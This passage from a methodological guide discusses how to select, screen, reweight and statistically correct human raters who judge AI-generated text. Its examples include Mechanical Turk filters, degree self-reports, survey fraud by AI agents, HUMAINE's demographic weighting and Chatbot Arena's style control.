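Mechanical Turk workers scored 200 human-written story excerpts for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and enjoyment, with three workers per story. The researchers ran the task four times with new workers and increasingly strict filters. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and is interpreted much like kappa. For coherence, alpha rose from 0.02 with no filter to 0.06 when workers needed an approval rate above 90%, 0.08 when they also needed 1,000 approved tasks, and 0.14 when they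 also had to live in an English-speaking country.

Even the last of these gains is doubtful. When the researchers repeated the task on two other days with all the filters, alpha was −0.03 and 0.13. The day of the week, or who happened to be online, affected alpha as much as the filters did.

Approval rates are high partly because researchers seldom reject anyone's work. Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of workers have an approval rate of 98% or more, so a cutoff at that level would exclude only about 5% of workers. A good record may also belong to someone other than the person using it. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people buy and sell Mechanical Turk worker identities.

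Reading time was more informative. Karpinska and colleagues removed workers whose median time was under 40 seconds per story, which discarded 42% of the ratings on average. Requiring a 99% approval rate and 10,000 approved tasks barely helped, since 35% of the ratings still came from workers that fast. The researchers had to calculate the times themselves because the platform's clock keeps running while a worker does other tasks. It recorded an average of 360 seconds for one worker whose real average was 22.

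On one of the days, removing the fast workers raised the average coherence score for the human-written stories from 3.92 to 4.33. Three English teachers gave the same stories an average of 4.38, so in this case the time filter brought the workers' average closer to that of specialists.

The teachers also distinguished the human stories from GPT-2's much better than the filtered workers did. For relevance, the teachers gave the human stories 3.82 and GPT-2's 2.54. The workers gave the human stories between 3.46 and 3.71, depending on the day, and GPT-2's 3.44. But when new workers saw a human story and a GPT-2 story on the same screen, they gave the human stories 3.49 and GPT-2's 2.70. Showing the stories together helped workers distinguish them more than any approval filter had.

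An agreement statistic would not have identified the teachers as the better raters. On the human stories, the teachers' alpha was 0.14 for coherence and 0.25 for relevance, and the workers' alpha on the first day was 0.14 and 0.27. The teachers' advantage may come partly from practice. They said they needed 10 to 20 stories to get used to the scale, and most workers rated only one or two.

### Testing raters on the task

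Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, tried to find good raters before the main task. They admitted 200 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States who had more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. The workers studied examples and then answered yes/no questions about three summaries, such as whether each was faithful to its source. As an attention check, one summary came with a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers.

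The attention check removed 62 people. Only 26 of the others matched the researchers' answers closely enough to continue. The next stage tested endurance with about an hour of scoring how well summaries captured the most important information. Seven of the 26 never started it and another seven gave up, leaving 12. Finding those 12 cost $514, or about $43 each.

Finally, the researchers invited the 12 to compare summaries with a reference summary, and eight finished the task. The researchers also gave it to 276 workers who had passed only the platform filters.

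| Workers | Number | Task | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who took the first test | 200 | Yes/no questions | 0.25 |
| Those who passed the attention check | 138 | Yes/no questions | 0.41 |
| Those who finished the endurance test | 12 | Scores from 1 to 10 | 0.40 |
| Selected workers | 8 | Final task, scores from 1 to 5 | 0.53 |
| Unselected workers | 276 | Final task, scores from 1 to 5 | 0.08 |

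Selection may not explain all of the gap between 0.53 and 0.08. The selected workers also had training, and each rated all 30 sets of summaries, while the unselected workers rated about two sets each. Excluding unselected workers who read too fast or rated fewer than three sets barely changed alpha, so reading time was a less useful screen here than in the story experiment.

Vetting by a recruitment company worked about as well as the researchers' own tests. Eight workers from CloudResearch, which maintains its own panels, reached an alpha of 0.51.

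It is unclear whether the selected workers were more or less accurate. On a sample of 50 questions, their scores had a correlation of 0.03 with expert judgements, but the 95% confidence interval was too wide to be informative (−0.61 to 0.65). GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the same judgements, so the experts' answers were at least predictable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure doesn't guarantee correctness and suggest adding a check for it.

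Attention checks have a similar limit. In Hosking and colleagues' study, nearly all raters noticed when a response answered the wrong request, but they still missed most factual errors. A rater can pass an attention check by reading carefully, without looking anything up. For a study of correctness, a better test would contain planted errors like those in Wu and Aji's answers and admit people who found them, with or without a degree. The endurance test mainly selects people who have a free hour and are willing to work for $7.50.

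### Choosing the rules before seeing the results

Researchers can also remove careless answers after collecting them, but this lets them favour their own system, perhaps without meaning to. For example, if a rival system comes out ahead when they drop answers given in under 60 seconds, but not when they drop those given in under 90, they may come to see the 90-second cutoff as more reasonable.

In *CWF*, a September 2026 paper on popular science writing, Fu, Tang and colleagues avoided this by applying their rules before they looked at which system had written each article. Children, teenagers and adults read articles from six systems and answered 40 questions about each. The researchers removed incomplete and duplicate questionnaires, as well as people who took less than a third of their group's median time or gave the same answer to all 40 questions. They also looked for contradictory answers,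 using nine questions with reversed wording. For example, a reader who agreed that an article was easy to follow should not also have agreed that it was hard to understand.

They kept 540 of 585 questionnaires (92.3%). When they put back the people excluded for speed or contradictions, no system's overall score moved by more than 0.041 on the 0-to-5 scale, and the top three systems stayed in the same order.

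This shows that the result didn't depend on those two rules, but it is weak evidence that the rules improved the data. Only three of the 98 participants were excluded for speed or identical answers. The other five who were excluded had incomplete sets or failed an identity check. The paper also gives no numerical cutoff for the rule about contradictions, which left room for judgement. Still, the researchers removed whole participants, and everyone who stayed had rated all six systems, so the exclusions could not leave one system with fewer ratings than another.

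### When disagreement is sincere

Selecting raters who agree with one another is riskier than removing those who rush. Suppose 70% of users prefer warm replies and 30% prefer brief ones. Each rater compares ten pairs of one warm and one brief reply, and the warm replies get 70% of the votes. If the researchers then drop everyone who usually disagrees with the majority, the warm replies get 100% of the votes and agreement is perfect, but the results no longer include the preference of the 30% who like brief replies.

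The rule removes some sincere raters before careless ones. A person who clicks at random will side with the majority in about five of the ten pairs, while someone who sincerely prefers brief replies never will. Researchers can distinguish the two by showing some pairs again later with the order reversed. The person who prefers brief replies will choose the same reply both times, but the random clicker will do so only half the time.

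Disagreements between raters often have mixed causes. Karpinska and colleagues asked two of their teachers to rescore the 60 stories on which the two had differed most. In about 20% of cases, a teacher disagreed with their own earlier score, which suggests a lapse. Other differences were deliberate. When a story contained slang, one teacher gave it a high score for grammar because the slang suited the prompt, and the other gave it a low score because the slang broke the rules. Discarding one teacher's scores as outliers would have left the other's definition of "grammar" in place without anyone having chosen it.

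Statistical filters have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues applied one that estimates each worker's competence from the pattern of everyone's answers. At the strictest cutoff, alpha among the unselected workers rose to 0.75, but only 7.6% of them remained and 12 of the 30 sets had no ratings left. Agreement nearly always rises when researchers keep only the raters who agree with each other. The filter may also remove raters who are right, because someone who spots a false claim that everyone else missed will look like an outlier.

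Whether exclusion is fair depends on what the rating is for. A test can screen out raters who make mistakes, such as saying that a summary matches its source when it plainly doesn't, but disliking a popular style is not a mistake.

### Can researchers trust a reported degree?

An education restriction usually relies on what people say about themselves. In *Lie for a Dime*, Chandler and Paolacci (2016) ran four studies on Mechanical Turk and found that, to get into a study, a substantial number of people misrepresented characteristics such as their demographics or the products they owned. Some did so when the study stated its criteria, and others worked the criteria out after being turned away or from experience with similar studies. Lab Manager's *When Research Participation Pays, Some People Lie* reports that 10% to 23% of participants in a paid survey about flu vaccination misled researchers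 about whether they qualified.

False claims do more damage when the required characteristic is rare. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a study that requires a bachelor's degree, 400 of them have one, and 10% of the other 600 falsely claim to. The study admits 460 people, and 13% of them are lying. If the study instead requires graduate training in psychology, which only 20 of the applicants have, the same rate of lying produces 98 false claims, and 83% of the 118 people admitted are lying. Studies that need specialists therefore have more reason to check credentials than studies that only require a bachelor's degree.

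A self-reported degree requirement also selects for dishonesty, because it turns away people without degrees who tell the truth and admits those who lie.

Platforms can reduce lying about education by asking about it when people join, before they have a reason to lie to get into a particular study. But members may still learn which profile answers bring more work. Prolific checks new members' identity documents against a live video selfie, which is good evidence of their identity but doesn't verify their education. A short test of reading or subject knowledge is harder to fake, unless the rater asks a chatbot for the answers.

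### Raters who use AI

A rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better submits the chatbot's choice as their own. If many raters do this, they add the models' preferences to the biases raters already share, and agreement may rise because they are consulting similar models.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) measured how often people in the United States used AI in a survey about drones in July and August 2025, by recording copying and pasting and by asking participants directly. On Prolific, 8% of participants showed signs of using AI to write answers, compared with 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, although both groups had approval rates above 98%. The researchers could not confirm individual cases, and 40.8% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may not have been separate people.

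Common screens missed many of the suspected AI users. A rule against rushing would not have removed them, because the suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes and other participants took about six, although this difference was not statistically significant. Excluding everyone who failed a comprehension question would have removed about 15 of the 46 suspected AI users (67.4% passed) and 14 of the 153 others (90.9% passed). The difference in pass rates may reflect the platform more than the use of AI, because 41 of the 46 suspected AI users were on Mechanical Turk and nearly all of the 153 others were on Prolific.

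Graduates may be more likely than other people to use AI to answer survey questions. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) describes a survey of about 800 Prolific users in which nearly a third said they had used AI to help answer open-ended questions. College-educated people were among the groups more likely to say so. They may have been more willing to admit it, and habits have probably changed since. But if the difference is real, a degree requirement would raise the share of AI-assisted answers.

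AI may be answering some surveys in place of people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of quality checks, including logic puzzles and questions designed to expose machines. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing checks in one survey is much easier than maintaining a believable account on a platform that monitors its members. One of these researchers works for Prolific, a survey recruitment platform, and another has advised it.

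Estimates of how common such agents are differ widely. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), which covers 5,200 respondents from ten platforms, found agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or less elsewhere. Most of these looked like old-fashioned scripted bots. Differences in quality between human respondents on different kinds of platform mattered several times more than agents did, and panels that recruit their own members did best. Prolific, which runs such a panel, funded the study and supplied the detector. Westwood points out in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) that outside researchers can't test the detector.

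*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* gives much higher figures. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. People are probably more careful with a researcher in the room, so some of those who failed online could be inattentive humans. Robinson, in *The Bots Have Arrived*, estimates that autonomous agents make up less than 0.1% of traffic on CloudResearch, his own company's platform, but this counts only the agents the company detected.

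Preventing AI use is difficult. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still appeared to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data. Asking people on Prolific not to use AI was cheaper and may have worked better. Suspected use fell from four people in 50 to none, though a drop that small could be due to chance.

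Stricter verification can exclude honest people. UC Riverside (2026) describes a study in which phone and video calls helped confirm who was eligible, but many people never responded to the request. The researchers were particularly concerned about groups that face stigma and have good reasons to protect their privacy.

Raters may use AI at a different rate from people whom a survey asks for written opinions. Clicking on a score takes less effort than consulting a chatbot, but comparing two long answers properly takes much more. Raters who only click have nothing to paste into the form, so researchers can't use pasted text to detect AI use. Researchers can record whether raters copy the outputs they are judging, but this misses raters who take screenshots.

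## Can bias be corrected without excluding raters?

Researchers can keep every rater and adjust the results afterwards. They can reweight groups of raters to match the target population, or estimate and adjust for each rater's harshness or the advantage an answer gets from its length and tone. These corrections use only the judgements raters have already made, so they can't reveal an error that every rater missed.

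### Giving small groups more weight

Post-stratification reweights groups of raters to match their shares in the target population. Suppose 40% of a chatbot's users are graduates, but 80 of the 100 raters on a panel are. Graduates give a text 3.4 on average and other people give it 3.8. The panel's plain average is 3.48. Weighting the group averages by 40% and 60% gives 3.64, the average for all users.

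Weighting makes the average less precise, because the 20 raters without degrees now determine 60% of the result and their random errors count for more. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 in both groups, the weighted average is about as precise as an average of 50 representative raters.

The method also assumes that those 20 people resemble other users without degrees. They may not, since they joined a rating platform and passed its filters. Post-stratification can't undo an education restriction, because a panel that admits only graduates has nobody without a degree to give more weight to.

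### How HUMAINE ranks chatbots

Petrova and two colleagues at Prolific applied post-stratification to comparisons of chatbots in a project called HUMAINE. The 23,404 participants from the United States and Britain compared 28 models. The researchers recruited from 22 groups, each defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation.

Participants chose their own topic and sent each message to two anonymous models at once, for at least three turns. An AI monitor warned people who made little effort, and the researchers removed those with three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample. Participants then compared the models on four criteria: task performance and reasoning; communication style; how smoothly the model adapted to the conversation; and trust, ethics and safety. They also chose an overall winner, and could call a tie on any of the five questions.

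A statistical model turns the answers to each question into a ranking:

1. It gives every chatbot a baseline skill, θ.
2. It gives every chatbot an adjustment for each age group, ethnic group and political group. The adjustment is positive if the group likes that chatbot more than people in general do.
3. For each comparison, it adds up the adjustments that apply to the rater, giving u_A for chatbot A and u_B for chatbot B. A's advantage is then η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B)/√3. Dividing by √3 keeps the combined effect of three traits on the same scale as the effect of one.
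4. It converts the advantage into probabilities. A wins with probability e^η/Z, B wins with probability e^(−η)/Z, and they tie with probability ν/Z. Z is the sum of the three numerators, and ν is larger for questions that produce more ties.
5. It averages each chatbot's adjustments using census shares, adds the result to the baseline skill, and calculates how many points the chatbot would expect from playing all the others once. A win is worth one point and a tie half a point.

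Small groups could produce large adjustments by chance. *HUMAINE*, Prolific's introduction to the project, explains that all the adjustments for a trait share a "volume control". For example, the model increases the adjustments for age if age groups differ consistently, and shrinks them towards zero if they don't.

### What changed between groups

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28. On average, a chatbot's rank within an age group was 2.8 places away from its overall rank, compared with 1.3 places for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Magistral Medium, a model by the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups.

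Chance explains some of this movement, because many of the lower-ranked chatbots had nearly equal scores. But chance should affect all three traits, so it probably doesn't explain why the figure for age was about twice the others. The order of ethnicity and politics is less certain, because in an earlier release with 27 models, Prolific found more disagreement between ethnic groups than between political ones.

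Age may also be a proxy for topic, since participants chose their own topics and the model has no term for topic. If older people ask more about health and younger people more about technology, their rankings could differ even if they would judge any given answer the same way.

Participants declared a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time on the overall winner. Prolific suggests that the chatbots may have reached a similar standard on trust, ethics and safety, or that the question often did not apply. The second explanation is plausible, since people who ask about sport or cooking seldom give a chatbot the chance to do anything unsafe. The ties therefore don't show that the chatbots were equally safe.

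Ties also make differences harder to detect. With an advantage of 0.2 and a tie rate of 10%, chatbot A wins 54% of comparisons and B wins 36%. With the same advantage and a tie rate of 65%, A wins 21% and B wins 14%. At the higher tie rate, a study would need more than two and a half times as many comparisons to detect the difference just as reliably.

### What census weights leave out

With census weights, HUMAINE's ranking reflects the views of adults in general, including people who never use a chatbot. A developer who wants to know what existing users think would need weights that match that group.

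The researchers did not sample or weight by education, which Petrova mentions only as a possible extension. The project therefore can't show whether graduates rank chatbots differently. If they do, and the panel has too many of them, weighting by age, ethnicity and politics will correct the ranking only to the extent that those traits correlate with education.

The model also adds up the effects of age, ethnicity and politics, as though being young had the same effect on preferences whatever a person's politics. The researchers checked this assumption using tie rates. Combinations of traits accounted for between 7% and 50% of the variation in tie rates between groups, depending on the country and the traits, though some of the groups were tiny. Tie rates are an indirect test, because two groups can call ties equally often and still prefer different chatbots.

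Prolific supplied the participants and employs all three researchers, and it stands to gain if developers decide they need demographically balanced panels. But unlike Scale AI, it has published the data behind its ranking, so others can test the conclusions.

Weighting groups of raters differently can't remove a bias that every group shares. In Wu and Aji's experiment, Mechanical Turk workers rated a long answer with one minor factual error 104 Elo points above a short correct answer, and raters with a master's degree rated it 108 points above. Any weighting of these two groups leaves the answer with the error more than 100 points ahead. That is the wrong result for a study of correctness, though it may be fair for a study of satisfaction because the long answer contained more information.

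Weighting also can't separate qualities that raters don't distinguish. In HUMAINE's pilot study, 514 people answered 30 questions about each chatbot. An analysis that treated task effectiveness and reasoning as different qualities estimated the correlation between them at 1.006. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so the estimate means that the answers did not distinguish the two. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but chatbots that reason well may also do tasks well.

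### Adjusting for harsh raters

Group weights treat all members of a group alike, but individuals also differ in how they use a scale. The simplest correction is to standardise each rater's scores by subtracting that person's average and dividing by their standard deviation. If one rater gives three texts 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 3, 5 and 7, both sets of scores become −1, 0 and +1.

Standardising works if all the raters score the same texts, or a random selection of them. If one rater scores only system A and another only system B, both systems will average zero, however good or bad they are. Standardising can also exaggerate small differences. A rater who thinks ten texts are nearly equal might give nine of them a 4 and one a 5. After standardising, the text with a 5 is 2.8 standard deviations above that rater's average.

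Models such as the many-facet Rasch model estimate rater severity and text quality together, so they can account for some raters having scored better texts. This requires some texts to be scored by more than one rater. Suppose a strict rater gives system A an average of 3.6 and a lenient rater gives system B an average of 4.0. On ten texts that both raters scored, the lenient rater's scores are 0.8 points higher on average. Moving each rater's scores 0.4 points towards the other's gives 4.0 for A and 3.6 for B, which reverses the ranking.

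Without the shared texts, nobody could tell a lenient rater from one who had received better work. Even ten shared texts are too few here to tell which system is better. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.8, the estimated difference in severity has a standard error of 0.36, so System A's new lead of 0.4 points could easily be chance.

If every rater scores every item, as in Huang and colleagues' study of product ideas, correcting for raters who are consistently harsh or lenient does not change how the items compare. This makes one of Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's results puzzling. In the raw averages for news summaries, a model called T5 did best among the AI systems. After the correction, two systems trained on human feedback overtook both T5 and the summaries written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the change to harsh raters and to raters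 who favoured the middle of the scale. Yet they also report that most raters scored all 19 sets of summaries for each article they covered, so consistent harshness or leniency should largely cancel out.

The change may be due to the raters' use of the middle of the scale or to the method. The researchers fitted a separate model to each system because they could not get a single model to work for all of them. Each model may have its own zero point for severity, which would make scores from different models hard to compare. The researchers describe the analysis as a proof of concept, and the new ranking is best read that way too.

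A rater's severity may also vary. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises the usual assumptions that each rater is equally severe towards everyone they assess and that the order of the work doesn't matter. A rater of AI output might be strict only with chatbots that hedge, or become stricter after an hour. Subtracting one number from all the rater's scores would leave both patterns in the data. Researchers can look for them by comparing each score with the one the statistical model predicts, as *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* does with ratings of summaries. If a rater's scores for one system are nearly always lower than predicted, a single severity figure doesn't describe that rater.

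Correcting for a rater's severity cannot reveal a factual error that the rater missed. If a lenient rater overlooks a false claim and gives the text a 5, the correction might lower that score to 4.6, but it would also lower the same rater's 5 for an accurate text to 4.6. The two scores remain equal because nothing in them shows which text contains the false claim.

### Length, formatting and tone

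Public leaderboards make a different kind of correction. They leave the raters alone and estimate how much an answer's style helped it win. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how this works on Chatbot Arena, the best-known site where users compare anonymous chatbots. The usual calculation gives each model a strength, β, and finds the strengths that best predict the votes. Style control adds terms for features of the two answers:

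P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

σ again converts a difference into a probability. Each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, such as length or the number of headers, lists or bold phrases, and each γ is the effect of that feature on the vote. For length, z is the difference divided by the combined length, so 20 extra words count for more when the other answer has 20 words than when it has 500.

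Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.019 to 0.031 for lists, headers and bold text. If the length coefficient refers to a difference of one standard deviation, as is usual for normalised features, an answer longer by that much would beat an otherwise equal one about 56% of the time.

The correction changed some models' ranks substantially. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Claude 3 Opus's rank also depended on which features the correction included. It was 14th after controlling for length alone and 8th after controlling for formatting alone.

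Scale AI uses a similar equation. In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led the company's leaderboard without style control, and GPT-5 Chat was second. Controlling for length, formatting and loading time put GPT-5 Chat first and Gemini fourth. Controlling for length alone also moved Gemini to fourth. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in HUMAINE too, which does not control for style. The two projects had different participants and tasks, so their rankings might have differed even with the same controls. But whether Gemini was the best chatbot of its time depends partly on whether users' preference for long answers counts as part of quality.

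Arena, as the site is now called, later extended the method to tone. For *Sentiment Control*, a language model sorted answers into five categories, from very negative to very positive, and the researchers counted emojis. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After the correction, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

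### When style is part of the answer

The same data show how style control can go wrong. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, and Arena suggests this is because users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. In those cases, a correction that treats the harsh tone as a matter of style removes credit for following instructions.

Length poses the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose model A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, and its answers are typically one standard deviation longer. Removing the whole effect of length (a coefficient of 0.249) reduces A's win rate to 54%. But if half of that effect comes from useful explanations in the extra words, only the other half should be removed, which gives 57%. Researchers can't tell from the votes alone which figure is right. LMSYS acknowledges that length may go together with real quality, and proposes randomised experiments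 to separate them. Researchers could, for instance, show some users a concise answer and others a padded version of it.

The uncorrected ranking is usually the better starting point for a study of user satisfaction, because the study is meant to measure users' taste. The corrected ranking is more useful to someone who suspects that a developer has padded its answers to win votes.

Style control also cannot correct for features that nobody measured. A model can sound confident without adding words, headings or emojis, so one that states falsehoods confidently could keep most of its advantage. The effects of style also vary between tasks. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 the site went back to the ordinary calculation for chatbots with web search, because style affected those votes differently.

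The same kind of equation can correct for factors unrelated to an answer's quality. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from comparisons that interrupt an ordinary chat. It found that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model the user had already been talking to, so it added a term for each bias. These corrections are easier to defend than style control, since appearing on the left doesn't make an answer more useful to anyone.

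### When a study needs fact-checkers

If a study claims that one system is more accurate than another, someone has to check the facts. Multiplying raters' error counts by a fixed factor can't replace this check, because raters miss a larger share of the errors in some texts than in others. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment on tone, raters reported just over half as many factual errors as the researchers did in cautious texts, but only about a tenth as many in assertive ones.

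Asking raters a separate question about errors may be enough to correct the bias when the errors are easy to see. Most people can tell whether an answer refuses the request or ignores the required format. They can also check a short summary if they have the source and enough paid time to read it. Ideally, one group answers these questions and another gives the overall scores, because a checklist of errors changes what people reward.

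Experts are necessary when finding an error takes knowledge that ordinary raters lack, or when an answer could be dangerous because of what it leaves out. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), ten specialists spent more than 120 hours assessing 200 summaries and marking 1,800 medical concepts in them, or at least 36 minutes per summary. They scored correctness, completeness, conciseness, usefulness and preference separately. They also wrote down their reasons for the first three scores, so other specialists can check their reasoning.

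Careful checking is expensive even without specialists. Gehrmann and colleagues describe a procedure for finding factual errors that took a rater 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30 per 300-word text. At that price, checking 100 texts from each of two systems would cost $6,000. If 20% of one system's texts and 10% of the other's contained an error, the difference would be only about two standard errors from zero.

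A study can limit the cost of fact-checking by collecting preferences on all its texts but checking the facts in only a random sample. The sample has to be random because people who choose which texts to check tend to pick the ones that look suspicious, and so miss errors that are stated confidently. The study should report preference and accuracy separately, so that a pleasant style can't make up for false statements.

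### Describing the raters

Readers can judge a correction only if they know who the raters were and what they did. Many papers don't even report the question they asked raters. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a survey of 165 papers on generated text, which together contained 478 questions about quality. For 58% of the questions, the papers did not define the quality being rated, and for 65% they did not give the exact wording.

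| What to report | What readers can then judge |
|---|---|
| Target population | Whose judgement the scores should represent |
| Recruitment, eligibility rules and how anyone verified them | Who could not take part |
| Raters excluded afterwards, with the rule and when the researchers chose it | Whether exclusions favoured one system |
| Raters' education beside that of the target population | Whether reweighting is necessary, and whether it is possible |
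| Domain expertise, separately from education | Which errors the raters could have recognised |
| Exact questions, and what raters knew about the source | What the scores measure |
| Pay, time per text and permission to look things up | Whether raters had a chance to check facts |
| Number of raters per text, and which raters scored which texts | Whether harsh raters could have affected one system more |
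| Results with and without each correction | How far the conclusion depends on the correction |

The description "Raters had at least a bachelor's degree" gives an eligibility rule but omits whether the results are meant to describe graduates, all users or the accuracy of the text. It would be more informative to report, for example, that the target population was adult users of a health chatbot, that 92% of raters reported a degree compared with 45% of users, that nobody verified the degrees, and that no rater had medical training.

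Gehrmann and colleagues also cite a recommendation by Prabhakaran and colleagues (2021) to release each rater's scores and collect information about raters' backgrounds. Other researchers could then apply different weights, estimate each rater's severity, or see whether a minority consistently disagreed. Publishing the scores and backgrounds together can identify a rater who has an unusual combination of age, ethnicity and occupation. Broad categories, such as age bands, reduce this risk and are usually detailed enough for reweighting.
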